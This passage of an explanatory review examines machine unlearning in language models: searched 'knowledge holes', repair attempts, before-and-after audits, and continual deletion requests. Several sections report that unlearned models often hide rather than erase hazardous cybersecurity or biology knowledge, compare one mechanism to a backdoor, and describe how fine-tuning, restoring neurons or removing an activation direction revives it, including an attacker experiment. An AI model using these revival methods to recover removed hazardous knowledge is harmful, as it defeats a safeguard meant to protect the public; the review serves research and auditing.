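Nearly all the damage to the model's answers on adjacent questions in the LLMU run came while the last two harmful answers were disappearing. At step 600, the model still gave harmful answers to two of the 50 forget-set prompts and got the lowest score on 0.6% of adjacent questions. At step 740, it gave no harmful answers but got the lowest score on 38.5% of adjacent questions. A developer who could accept a few harmful answers, perhaps because an output filter would catch them, might avoid much of this damage by stopping earlier.

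Stopping unlearning early wouldn't remove the holes. At step 400, when more than half the forget-set prompts still got harmful answers and the adjacent questions showed almost no damage, the search found questions on which the model averaged 1.7 out of 10.

### Judges, small models and cost

GPT-4o mini judged answers during the search, filtered the questions and did the final scoring, so its mistakes could affect every stage. To check the scoring, Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three random seeds and had three judges score the results. These runs trained all the model's weights, whereas the main experiments trained only a small set of added ones. Depending on the judge, 58–61% of answers to searched questions received the lowest score, compared with 21–24% for adjacent questions. The MT-Bench score changed little, from 6.70 to 6.62.

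The holes therefore don't depend on one judge, although all three judges were OpenAI models. Their number depends on the training set-up, since the main experiment had 89.4% on searched questions. The average score on adjacent questions also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

Judges rarely have trouble recognising gibberish, but deciding whether a harmless question overlaps with the forget set is harder, and Ko and colleagues relied on GPT-4o mini alone for this. *ConceptGuard* (2026), which pairs harmful questions with harmless ones on the same concepts, used more human oversight. GPT-5 wrote the harmless questions under manual supervision, and a validation step checked that each one kept the concept but dropped the harmful intent. Cohen's kappa for agreement between the validators was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.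 Ko and colleagues' searched set for RMU had only 75 questions, so a few people could have checked it in an afternoon.

As in the studies of distance, the models were small (about 7 billion weights), and the holes may differ in a much larger commercial model. Each question the search tries requires an answer from the unlearned model and a call to the judge. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the search adds to the computation, although varying six of its settings, one at a time, barely changed the results. A provider would have to repeat the search after every change to the weights, because the holes differ from one unlearned model to the next.

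### Existence and frequency

The paper's abstract leads with a figure of 98.7%, measured on questions that Ko and colleagues kept because the model had already failed on them. It is therefore not the model's general failure rate. Any search that finds 75 failures and then retests the model on them will report a figure near 100%. The remaining 1.3% is a single question, which the model probably answered better the second time. The figure shows that holes exist and that the search can find them.

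The 45.7% for adjacent questions is closer to a real rate, since they weren't chosen because the model failed them. It applies to questions that a language model writes from keywords in a biology corpus. With only 105 questions, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

As with a damage curve, a provider can turn such results into a failure rate in use only by weighting each question by how often users ask it:

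failure rate = sum over all questions q of p(q) × f(q)

Here p(q) is the share of requests that ask q, and f(q) is the probability that the model answers it badly. Suppose one request in 1,000 resembles the adjacent biology questions and 45.7% of those fail. A service with ten million requests a day would then give about 4,570 bad answers a day on this subject, which is 0.046% of all its answers. If only one request in 100,000 resembles them, the service would give about 46. The laboratory result is the same in both cases, so only a sample of real requests can show which estimate is closer.

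The questions found by the search suggest that p(q) varies widely. Those found for RMU mostly concern viruses, vaccines and public health. One is how the cholera bacterium survives in the environment, which few people ask. But models changed with LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD all fail on the question of how best to lose weight, which millions of people might ask.

In principle, a provider could use importance sampling to correct for the way the search chooses questions. If users ask a question with probability p(q) and the search produces it with probability g(q), each failure would count with weight p(q)/g(q), so questions that the search produces more often than users ask them would count for less. This doesn't work on the published holes, because the policy's probability of producing each question changed throughout training and the final set omits the questions that the model answered well. A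 search meant for this purpose would have to record every question it tried and the probability of producing it.

Even then, the probability of a very rare failure is hard to estimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They note that importance sampling over input texts often finds no text that triggers the rarest events, and so estimates their probability as zero. Their experiments used very small models, and the event was the choice of one particular next word, which is much simpler than a bad answer.

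Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take a route that may suit a provider better. They measure how likely each test question is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it usually doesn't, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest questions to a much larger number of requests. If the individual probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad output is

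1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is about 63%. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They studied dangerous outputs, not failures after unlearning. Their method also assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as real requests, which isn't true of questions found by an adaptive search.

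### Two attempts at repair

A provider with a list of failing questions can try to repair the model by training it on them. Ko and colleagues tried this on the LLMU model in two ways. In one, they used ordinary training on the adjacent and searched questions. In the other, they trained the model to match a reference model's output probabilities on those questions. The reference was presumably the original model. After each repair, they ran the search again.

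| Model | Harm score | Adjacent questions: lowest score (%) | Searched questions used in repair (%) | Newly searched questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, no repair | 0.00 | 38.5 | – | 89.4 |
| Ordinary training | 0.10 | 0 | 10.6 | 65.5 |
| Matching output probabilities | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 15.0 |

The harm score is the share of forget-set prompts that got a harmful answer. Both repairs fixed the adjacent questions, but ordinary training brought back harmful answers on 10% of the prompts, and matching probabilities did so on 90%. The repair data contained only harmless questions, so the harmful knowledge must have survived in the weights. Matching probabilities seems to have undone most of the unlearning, which also explains why the new search found so much less. A provider that patches an unlearned model in response to complaints should retest the removal after each patch.

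The other attempt put the holes into the retained set and repeated the unlearning from the original model. The first run had used all 817 TruthfulQA questions as the retained set. The next used 600 searched questions, 100 adjacent ones and 117 from TruthfulQA, and two further rounds added new holes in the same way. Every round reached a harm score of zero. After the first repair round, the share of answers scoring below 2 on the 600 searched questions had dropped only from 89.7% to 62.0%, even though the model had just trained on them.

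The share of adjacent questions with the lowest score started at 38.5%, then was 8.1%, 65.2% and 27.6% over the three rounds. For newly searched questions, it stayed between 87% and 95%. Ko and colleagues conclude that closing some holes opens others, which they call an "onion effect". The adjacent scores suggest that repair is unreliable, but each round appears to be a single run, and results varied widely when Ko and colleagues repeated runs.

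The searched scores are less informative because the search keeps only questions the model fails. It will report a figure near 90% as long as enough holes exist, whether the model has a thousand or a million. Showing that repeated repair makes no progress would require measuring how much more searching it takes to find each new hole.

### Studies in 2026

Later researchers have mostly extended the finding with fixed sets of questions and have not repeated the search. In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), You, Chen and colleagues tested models that take images as well as text. They extracted general patterns from the harmful answers in the forget set, such as step-by-step instructions or the phrase "fill A with B", and used them to build new tasks on harmless subjects like cooking and gardening. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to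 10. MMVet in the table is a standard test of general ability with images.

| Model and method | Harmful answers (%) | MMVet | Answer quality on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 65.0 | 23.8 | 7.17 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 25.3 | 1.47 |
| KL-Min | 60.3 | 24.2 | 2.85 |
| SPAR | 0.0 | 25.4 | 7.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, original | 17.0 | 47.3 | 7.19 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 44.3 | 1.19 |
| KL-Min | 24.8 | 53.1 | 7.13 |
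| SPAR | 80.3 | 54.0 | 7.16 |

With RMU, both models again score near normal on MMVet even though their answers have collapsed. You et al. call such holes a systematic consequence of unlearning. KL-Min, which is essentially GAKL, left almost no hole in Qwen, but harmful answers became more common, so it failed to remove anything and isn't an example of clean unlearning.

SPAR, designed by You and colleagues, aims to prevent holes by shielding general sentence patterns from the removal. It works very well on LLaVA, but on Qwen it raised the rate of harmful answers from 17% to 80%, perhaps because it treated refusals as a general pattern and protected the wrong thing.

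Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tested whether unlearning harms a model's answers to questions that resemble the forget set in form or wording rather than subject. For a model that had unlearned the Challenger disaster, they included questions of the same form as the forget-set questions, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish a race, and unrelated questions that use the same word, such as which letter of "Challenger" is the first to appear twice. After unlearning with gradient difference, a 3-billion-weight Llama model's accuracy dropped from 36% to 6% on questions of the same form and from 70% to 42% on those sharing words. An earlier test had shown its accuracy on retained knowledge rising, because that test reused the training questions.

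Peleg and colleagues trained with a retained set that covered these different types of question. With gradient difference, average retained accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 23.8% when they used the old training data and 51.1% for the original model. Four of the five other methods they tested also retained more, and NPO retained slightly less. These results are more encouraging than those of the repeated repairs by Ko and colleagues, possibly because the retained set was broad from the start instead of being collected from earlier failures. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also tries to prevent damage in advance, by training more often on the retained examples closest to the forget set.

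A model can also answer a question correctly when it is asked alone but fail when the conversation includes material related to the removed subject. *RA²* (2026) tests for this by placing such material before ordinary questions without changing the correct answers. For example, a model might fail to help with a tax form after the user has discussed a virus with it, and a search that tries one question at a time would miss that failure.

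## Comparing the model before and after unlearning

Searching for knowledge holes requires defining a bad answer in advance, and Ko and colleagues' definition left out fluent wrong answers. An auditor who still has the original model can instead give it and the unlearned model the same prompts, compare their answers, and then judge which differences are damage. With access to the weights, the auditor can also compare the two models' activations to look for subjects that the unlearned model processes differently.

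Researchers have tried both comparisons on unlearned models. These were small models with published weights, and none was a commercial product.

### Proposing a difference, then testing it

People who compare two sets of answers by hand tire quickly and see patterns in noise. Two earlier tools use language models to do the reading instead. Report Cards (2024) writes summaries of how a model behaves. VibeCheck (2025) looks for informal traits ("vibes") that distinguish one model's answers from another's and checks whether they predict which model wrote an answer. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) object that neither tool controls which prompts the answers come from, so an apparent difference between the models may be a difference between the prompts. They also consider the statistical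 checks too weak for an audit, where changes are often small and false alarms are a serious problem.

The procedure introduced in "Detecting Collateral Damage from Machine Unlearning After Deployment" first uses embeddings to group a large set of prompts by meaning. The original model and the unlearned model both answer every prompt. For each group, a language model called the Hypothesizer reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes one statement about how the two models differ. One statement was that the original mostly gives concrete completions with some explanation, whereas the unlearned model often leaves answers incomplete or gets people's roles wrong.

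A second language model, the Discriminator, then tests the statement. It receives the statement, a new prompt and one answer, but not which model wrote the answer. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model rather than the other. Because the prompts are new, a statement that only fits a quirk of the 20 examples the Hypothesizer saw should fail. Finally, another language model summarises the confirmed statements for a human reader. Pope and colleagues leave testing the summary itself for future work.

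A statement is confirmed if another model could use it to tell the two models apart. Pope and colleagues warn that some clauses of a confirmed statement may still be inaccurate, since a statement that combines several differences is easier to confirm. The procedure also reports differences of any kind, so a person still has to decide whether a difference is damage, and whether unlearning or some other part of the update caused it.

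### AUC and false discoveries

To measure how well the scores separate the two models, Pope and colleagues use the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from one model scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the other. Suppose a high score means "more like the unlearned model", and three answers from the unlearned model score 70, 55 and 40, while three from the original score 60, 30 and 20. The unlearned model's answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. The AUC is about 0.5 for a useless statement and 1 for a perfect one.

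Chance alone can push the AUC above 0.5. With n answers from each model, the AUC of a useless statement varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of roughly

1 / √(6n)

The standard deviation of the AUC under chance is about 0.09 with 20 answers per model and 0.03 with 200. An AUC of 0.59 would therefore be weak evidence with 20 answers, but with 200 it would be about three standard deviations above chance. The Mann–Whitney U test gives a p-value, the probability of an AUC at least this high if the statement did not help tell the two models apart.

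The number of statements causes a further problem. If an auditor tests 135 useless statements and accepts every p-value below 0.05, about seven will pass by luck. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control this. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with

(i / m) × q

where q is the share of false discoveries they will tolerate, here 0.05. They find the highest rank whose p-value is below its threshold, and confirm that statement and every one ranked before it. With five hypotheses, it works like this:

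| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Below its threshold? | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No | No |

Rank 3 is the highest rank that passes, so the procedure confirms the first three results, including the second, which missed its own threshold. A plain cut-off of 0.05 would have confirmed four, and the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would have confirmed one. If the tests are independent, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the share of confirmed results that are false at 5% or less on average.

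This protection makes isolated damage harder to confirm. A hypothesis that stands alone among the 135 needs a p-value of at most 0.05/135, or about 0.0004, which requires an AUC of about 0.60 with 200 answers per model. If damage with an AUC of 0.59 affected a single group of prompts, the procedure would probably miss it, though it would confirm the same result as one of several.

### Planted personas and a model without Harry Potter

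Pope and colleagues first checked that the procedure could find a difference they had introduced themselves. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial Google model, with the same model prompted to adopt one of 36 personas, so the weights were unchanged. For each persona, they ran the procedure on prompts about the other 35, and repeated this four times. On average it confirmed 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses, with an AUC of 0.94. When they applied the hypotheses to prompts from other groups, the AUC was still 0.88.

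They then asked a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the confirmed statements described the planted persona. At least one did in every run, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a statement. So the procedure can find and correctly describe a strong change that affects nearly every answer. A planted persona is easier to detect than a loss of knowledge, however, because a model that has unlearned some facts about fungi still answers most prompts as before. The control did not include a planted loss of knowledge.

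The harder tests used three real changes to small Llama models. The first was training on examples of step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which changed the whole model. For the second, Pope and colleagues rewrote ten facts directly in the weights with a method called ROME. The third was the training Eldan and Russinovich used in 2023 to make Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter. The prompts came from three sets. The persona set has 135 categories of statements about personality and values, and TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions. BOLD has 23,679 prompts written to bring out stereotypes, and many of them ask the model to continue a text about a particular person or thing.

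The table gives the average number of confirmed hypotheses over three runs, with their mean AUC in brackets.

| Change to the model | Persona prompts (135 hypotheses) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning examples | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Ten edited facts | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Harry Potter unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

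The edited model shows the kind of unexpected change the method can find, although it is not a case of unlearning. The model often ignored the prompt and drifted to politics in Belarus, Albania or the USSR. One of the ten edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital, so the new facts had probably leaked into unrelated answers. The model also endorsed dominance and justified harm more readily. The usual persona test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, had shown almost no change.

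For the Harry Potter model, the persona prompts yielded no findings in any run. With BOLD, the procedure confirmed about 10 of 50 hypotheses, and the confirmed ones mostly described worse completions. The unlearned model left blanks or placeholders, repeated the prompt, gave people the wrong roles, and replaced facts with vague invented stories.

Pope and colleagues call this impact mild because the highest AUC was only 0.644. But AUC is a poor measure of harm to users. An AUC of 0.59 could mean that 18% of the answers in a group are so bad that they always get the higher score, while the rest are unchanged (0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59). It could equally mean that every answer got slightly vaguer. The difference would matter a lot to users, and an auditor would need to read a sample of answers to find out which had happened. The mean of 0.59 also excludes the 40 hypotheses that failed, and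 including only those that passed probably makes it a little high for their groups.

### How the choice of prompts decides the result

An auditor who had used only the persona prompts and TruthfulQA would have reported almost no side effects. BOLD, which was built to measure stereotyping, revealed some. It happened to contain many prompts about named people and things, and unlearning Harry Potter had involved training the model on names. Pope and colleagues read the lack of differences on the persona prompts as evidence that the procedure doesn't invent differences. That seems right, but it also shows that an audit can find no differences on one set of prompts when the model does have side effects.

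The damage may also have been worse on topics that these prompts didn't cover. An evaluation of the same Harry Potter model, listed by MATS, a research training programme, found collateral unlearning in related domains. This fits the studies of distance, which usually found the worst losses close to the target. A prompt set for auditing an unlearned model should therefore include many questions near the removed subject, as well as a sample of what users ask. A provider could take the user questions from its own logs, which is a form of replay.

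Grouping hides small areas of damage too. If 1% of the prompts in a group produce bad answers, a Hypothesizer that reads 20 pairs has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of them. It would then have to pick that one out from 19 normal pairs as the main difference between the models. Smaller groups would help, but each extra group adds a hypothesis, which makes the test stricter for all of them.

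The method is inexpensive. Proposing and testing a hypothesis cost about $0.09 on average, so all 200 hypotheses for one changed model cost about $18 per run. But the computation grows with the number of hypotheses and tests, and Pope and colleagues describe the method as "best suited for post-hoc audits rather than real-time monitoring". They also note that it compares typical answers, so it can miss rare failures and those that need an unusual prompt. They propose choosing new prompts where the two models already differ, which would make the method more like Ko and colleagues' search, and extending the test to conversations of several turns.

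### Comparing the models' internals

Changes in a model's activations may point to damage on subjects that nobody wrote prompts about. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such changes. The method requires the model's weights from before and after unlearning but not the forget set, so in principle an auditor could use it without knowing what the developer had removed.

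Kassem and colleagues compare the two models using a crosscoder, a small network that learns to describe the activations of both models with a shared list of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. They don't compare individual neurons, the units inside a layer that respond to patterns in the input, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so a list of changed neurons would be hard to interpret.

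For a given piece of text, let a₁ be the activations at some layer of the original model and a₂ those at the same layer of the unlearned one. The crosscoder computes

z = TopK( encoder(a₁, a₂) )

which is a long list of feature strengths, with all but the strongest set to zero. It then tries to rebuild each model's activations from that one list:

a₁ ≈ z · D₁  and  a₂ ≈ z · D₂

D₁ and D₂ are tables with one row per feature, and each row is the vector that the feature contributes to the corresponding model's rebuilt activations. Training adjusts the encoder and both tables to make these as close as possible to the real activations.

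Because the two models share z, differences between the tables show what changed. Suppose feature 5,012 is strong on text about how viruses copy themselves. If its row has length 2.0 in D₁ and 0.1 in D₂, the original model used the concept and the unlearned model hardly does. Kassem and colleagues also have a finer measure, latent scaling, which removes the feature from the reconstruction and calculates what multiple of its vector best fills the gap in each model. A multiple of 1.0 for the original and 0.2 for the unlearned model would mean that unlearning had weakened the feature without eliminating it. For their unlearning experiment, they used the simpler length comparison, which separated the features well.

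Each crosscoder was trained on layer 14 activations from about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) of general text, and learned roughly 100,000 features. Llama-3.1-70B then read the passages on which each feature was strongest and described what they had in common. A language model shortened each description to a label of one or two words, such as "religion". The labels of the changed features are the predicted side effects.

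### How good the predictions were

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on the removal of hazardous knowledge, as measured by *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which covers biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. RippleBench started from its biology questions. They applied RMU to Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B until the models scored about 30% on WMDP, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while scoring 52% on general capabilities. The correct answers were the MMLU subjects on which the model did worse after unlearning. To keep the test fair, they produced all the labels before looking at the MMLU categories.

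MNEME predicted the affected subjects with 96% accuracy for the 3B Llama model, 98% for Zephyr and 92% for the 8B Llama model, compared with 47% for random choice. Asking GPT-4o to name subjects that seem related to the removed material also did much worse than MNEME. The comparison with GPT-4o matters most, because a developer without MNEME would probably guess in the same way. It suggests that the activations contain information about side effects that common sense doesn't provide.

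But accuracy is a weak measure when few subjects are damaged. If unlearning had damaged three of MMLU's 57 subjects, a method that always predicted "no damage" would still be 95% accurate. Precision (the share of subjects predicted to be damaged that really were) and recall (the share of damaged subjects that the method predicted) are more informative. Kassem and colleagues give both for another experiment, in which they trained a model to write insecure code and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy was 92.2% and precision 91.5%, but recall was 63%, so the method missed more than a third of the damaged subjects.

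That table is also odd because it reports 100% precision for random guessing, which is only possible if every subject counted was damaged. Accuracy and recall would then have to be equal, as they are for random guessing but not for MNEME. The rows therefore can't all describe the same set of subjects, so the size of MNEME's advantage in that experiment is uncertain.

A larger limitation is that the experiment relies on MMLU for the correct answers. The method is meant to find damage that benchmarks miss, but the experiment could only check it on damage that a benchmark had already found. If a feature for cheese-making had vanished, this test could not have shown whether the model had become worse at answering questions about cheese. An auditor would have to write questions based on the feature's label, perhaps starting from the passages that activated the feature most, and then compare the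 model's answers before and after unlearning to see whether users would notice a difference.

The method also needs the weights of both models. In these experiments, Kassem and colleagues applied it only to layer 14, which they chose for its mix of grammar and meaning, so it could miss changes in how later layers turn knowledge into an answer.

### Whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

Unlearning can lower a model's scores by removing knowledge or by preventing the model from using it. The distinction affects how an auditor should read a comparison, because hidden knowledge can come back. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied this distinction in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, using individual neurons, which need no extra training. Their companion article argues that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, and that one neuron rarely contributes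 two unrelated concepts at once. This contradicts the premise of Kassem and colleagues' method. If Shone and Dunlap are right, an auditor could compare two models neuron by neuron without a crosscoder.

Shone and Dunlap used the 1,987 questions in the WMDP-cyber test to examine 23 published versions of models that other developers had tried to make forget cybersecurity. On the standard version of the test, where the model chooses A, B, C or D, the models' accuracy had dropped towards chance while their general performance held up, as Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct text still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

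The two measures can disagree because picking a letter also requires the model to match its answer to an option. A model might give the phrase "port 443" the highest probability after a question about encrypted web traffic, but fail to connect that phrase with the letter C. This extra step isn't needed when a user asks the question in ordinary words, without lettered options.

One weakness of the new measure is that a model that had never learned any cybersecurity could sometimes rank the correct text first because of its wording alone. A fair baseline would be the score of a model that never saw the material, such as one trained on filtered data. Infobae also notes that the study didn't test whether any of the 14 models could help someone carry out an attack. The result is also inconclusive for the other nine models, which may have lost the knowledge or may retain it in a form that is harder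 to detect.

Neuron activity showed two ways of hiding the knowledge. In the methods that did best on the standard test, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stayed weak on other text. These neurons flood the model with noise that ruins the calculation, which Shone and Dunlap compare to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. An earlier research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, similarly found that RMU mostly adds "junk" to a model's internal state in hazardous contexts, and that clearing this junk mostly restores coherent answers.

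With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simpler variant of NPO) and TAR, by contrast, the model appears to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that these methods raised the activity of neurons that respond to all text by 3 to 50 times, and by hundreds of times for TAR.

This difference is useful for predicting collateral damage. A trigger that responds to cybersecurity text should mostly harm requests that look like cybersecurity, such as an administrator's question about patching a server. Changing neurons that are active on all text should harm answers on every subject, and Infobae reports that the damage from the second group did extend to other text. TAR's losses at every distance in RippleBench fit this pattern. A provider that compared neuron activity before and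 after unlearning could therefore get an early idea of whether to look for damage near the target or everywhere. The provider would still need to confirm this guess with questions, because neither study tested such predictions.

Two further experiments support the view that the knowledge survives. In some of the unlearned models, restoring a few dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made the correct answer rank first again on some questions, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, Shone and Dunlap found that unlearning had shifted the model's internal signals in one common direction on cybersecurity questions. According to 凤凰网, removing only that shift raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

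Other evidence supports this. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models that seemed to have forgotten something looked different when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. In the evaluation listed by MATS, the Harry Potter model matched the original model on question-and-answer tasks about Harry Potter, the subject it had supposedly forgotten, even though it had lost ability in related domains. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, study how knowledge can persist after unlearning in fully interpretable networks.

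These results don't prove that complete removal is impossible, and the business magazine Inc. Russia points out that they apply only to the models and methods in the study. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that truly erased hazardous knowledge might do badly on the current tests. Erasing knowledge of cybersecurity would probably also remove related harmless knowledge, which the tests penalise. If so, the usual combination of a low score on the target and a high score on MMLU favours methods that hide knowledge rather than erase it. An auditor who finds almost no collateral damage in an unlearned model should then check whether it forgot anything.

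### What this means for repair

If unlearning hides dangerous facts, it may also have hidden the harmless ones that users miss. That would make repair easier, since a model needs much less training to use a fact it still holds than to learn a new one. *Deep Ignorance* quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who found that further training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain, and that a small amount of relevant training can revive them. Similarly, Kassem and colleagues partly reversed the side effects in unlearned or otherwise altered models by training them on the passages that most activated the changed features.

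But the removed knowledge is just as easy to revive, as Ko and colleagues saw when harmful answers returned after their repairs. In an October 2024 experiment described by 凤凰网, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger acted as attackers. They trained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about other removed facts that nobody could infer from the first group. Accuracy on these returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. A provider that repairs an unlearned virology model with a few hundred harmless virology questions is doing something uncomfortably similar, although with safer material.

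The probability measure could help a provider decide which losses to repair. Suppose users complain that an unlearned model no longer answers questions about vaccine storage correctly. The provider can write four possible answers and check which one the model assigns the highest probability. If the correct answer still ranks first, the knowledge is probably hidden rather than erased, and a few training examples may restore it. If it doesn't, the provider may have to train the model on the fact again, or could supply it through a search tool without changing the weights. This use of the measure is untested, but it requires little more than the comparison Shone and Dunlap already made.

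The way a method hides knowledge also limits the possible repairs. If the method uses a trigger, the provider would want to stop the noisy neurons from firing on harmless text without switching them off, because switching them off undoes the unlearning. If the damage affects all text, there may be no small set of examples to repair, and it may be better to return to the original model and unlearn with a different method. When retesting the removal after a repair, the provider should check the probabilities of full answers as well as the chosen letters, because accuracy on the letters can stay near 25% while the hidden knowledge becomes easier to reach.

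Shone and Dunlap suggest that developers separate dangerous information from the rest during training, because a finished model may be unable to forget cybersecurity knowledge that the forget set doesn't cover. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents research by AE Studio on doing this with removable modules, similar to those that Roland and colleagues describe. Removable modules would make damage easier to detect, because the provider could compare the same model with and without the module, and nothing else would differ.

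## Experiments that reproduce conditions after release

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers unlearned once, using a forget set they chose, and then tested the changed weights directly. A provider that accepts deletion requests keeps receiving them, and some may come from people who want to harm the model. The model that answers users can also differ from the one that engineers tested. Researchers have reproduced these conditions with small language models and image classifiers, some of them released by other research groups, but not with a commercial product.

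### One deletion after another

In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) imagine a blogging site whose language model was trained on its users' posts. Users occasionally close their accounts and ask the site to delete their posts. Each removal does some damage to the model, and the paper calls the buildup accumulative decline. It also describes cascading degradation, in which removing one blogger's posts weakens the model's memory of similar posts by others. When one of those bloggers later asks for deletion, the model has already partly forgotten their posts, but the provider still unlearns them at full strength and removes too much.

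They explain the effect with logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives a probability π to the correct label of an input x. A step of gradient ascent on that example moves the weights by an amount proportional to

(1 − π) · x

If the model is 95% sure of a record, the factor is 0.05. If an earlier removal has lowered its confidence to 60%, the factor is 0.40, and the same step moves the weights eight times as far. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove that, for two related forget sets, the second removal changes the classifier more when it follows the first than when it is applied to the original classifier. The proof doesn't establish how large the effect is in a language model.

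To measure that, they used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made the model unlearn four authors at a time, five times in a row. After the earlier removals, the model gave much lower probabilities to the answers about authors not yet removed. They compared this sequence with five separate removals that each started from the original model, tuned so that both approaches produced roughly equal forgetting. The sequence did more damage, and the gap grew with each removal. When they unlearned all the data requested so far at once, the model's general ability declined only mildly as requests accumulated.

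The table shows results for Phi-1.5, a small model. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines tests on the remaining invented authors, real authors, general facts and ordinary text. The original model scored 0.524.

| Method | After 1 removal | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.477 | 0.443 | 0.349 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
| NPO with retained examples | 0.482 | 0.447 | 0.381 | 0.309 | 0.184 |
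| Task vectors | 0.483 | 0.458 | 0.387 | 0.325 | 0.296 |
| ALKN | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.458 | 0.453 |

With NPO, the first removal lowered the score by 0.041 and the fifth lowered it by 0.125, although each covered four authors and the researchers halved the learning rate after every removal. A provider that tested only the first removal and multiplied its effect by five would have predicted a final score of about 0.317, but the model scored 0.184. The model forgot a similar amount each time, so the later removals weren't just more thorough. The gradient difference figures are harder to interpret because that method caused too little forgetting at first and too much by the end.

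The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the forget set, so that the copy knows the material better, and then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the model:

θ_unlearned = θ − λ(θ_trained − θ)

ALKN, Wuerkaixi and colleagues' own method, adds three protections to this. It sets a softer training target for text the model has already partly forgotten, steers each removal towards different weights, and takes smaller steps on weights that earlier removals changed. With ALKN, the model's score fell by 0.070 over the five removals, or 13% of the original score. The paper reports a drop of less than 0.06, but it measures from the end of the first removal.

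Unlearning also did more damage when a request resembled an earlier one. When the researchers removed three Harry Potter books in sequence from Llama-2-7B, both versions of NPO ended with a score of zero on retained text and on ordinary text. When they alternated between Harry Potter and BBC news articles, switching to a new subject did little harm, but the baseline methods did much worse when asked to remove news again. Requests to a real service are likely to resemble each other, since they come from people who used the same site for similar things.

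### Damage per request

The signal to log here is the damage that each request does, measured on one test that stays the same throughout:

d_t = U_(t−1) − U_t

U_t is the score after request t. A rising d_t for requests of similar size is the pattern Wuerkaixi and colleagues found, and comparing the total score with a fixed limit would reveal it only after much of the loss had happened. Before unlearning starts, a provider should also record how probable the forget set is under the current model compared with the original, which takes one pass over the requested text. If the probability has dropped a lot, unlearning at full strength is probably too much.

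*SAUL* (2026) describes a method that could use this information, since it stops unlearning the forget set once the model meets a chosen forgetting criterion. Text that the model has partly forgotten through earlier removals should meet the criterion sooner, although that is an inference from the design. If the criterion is too strict, the method can still remove related knowledge or harmless abilities.

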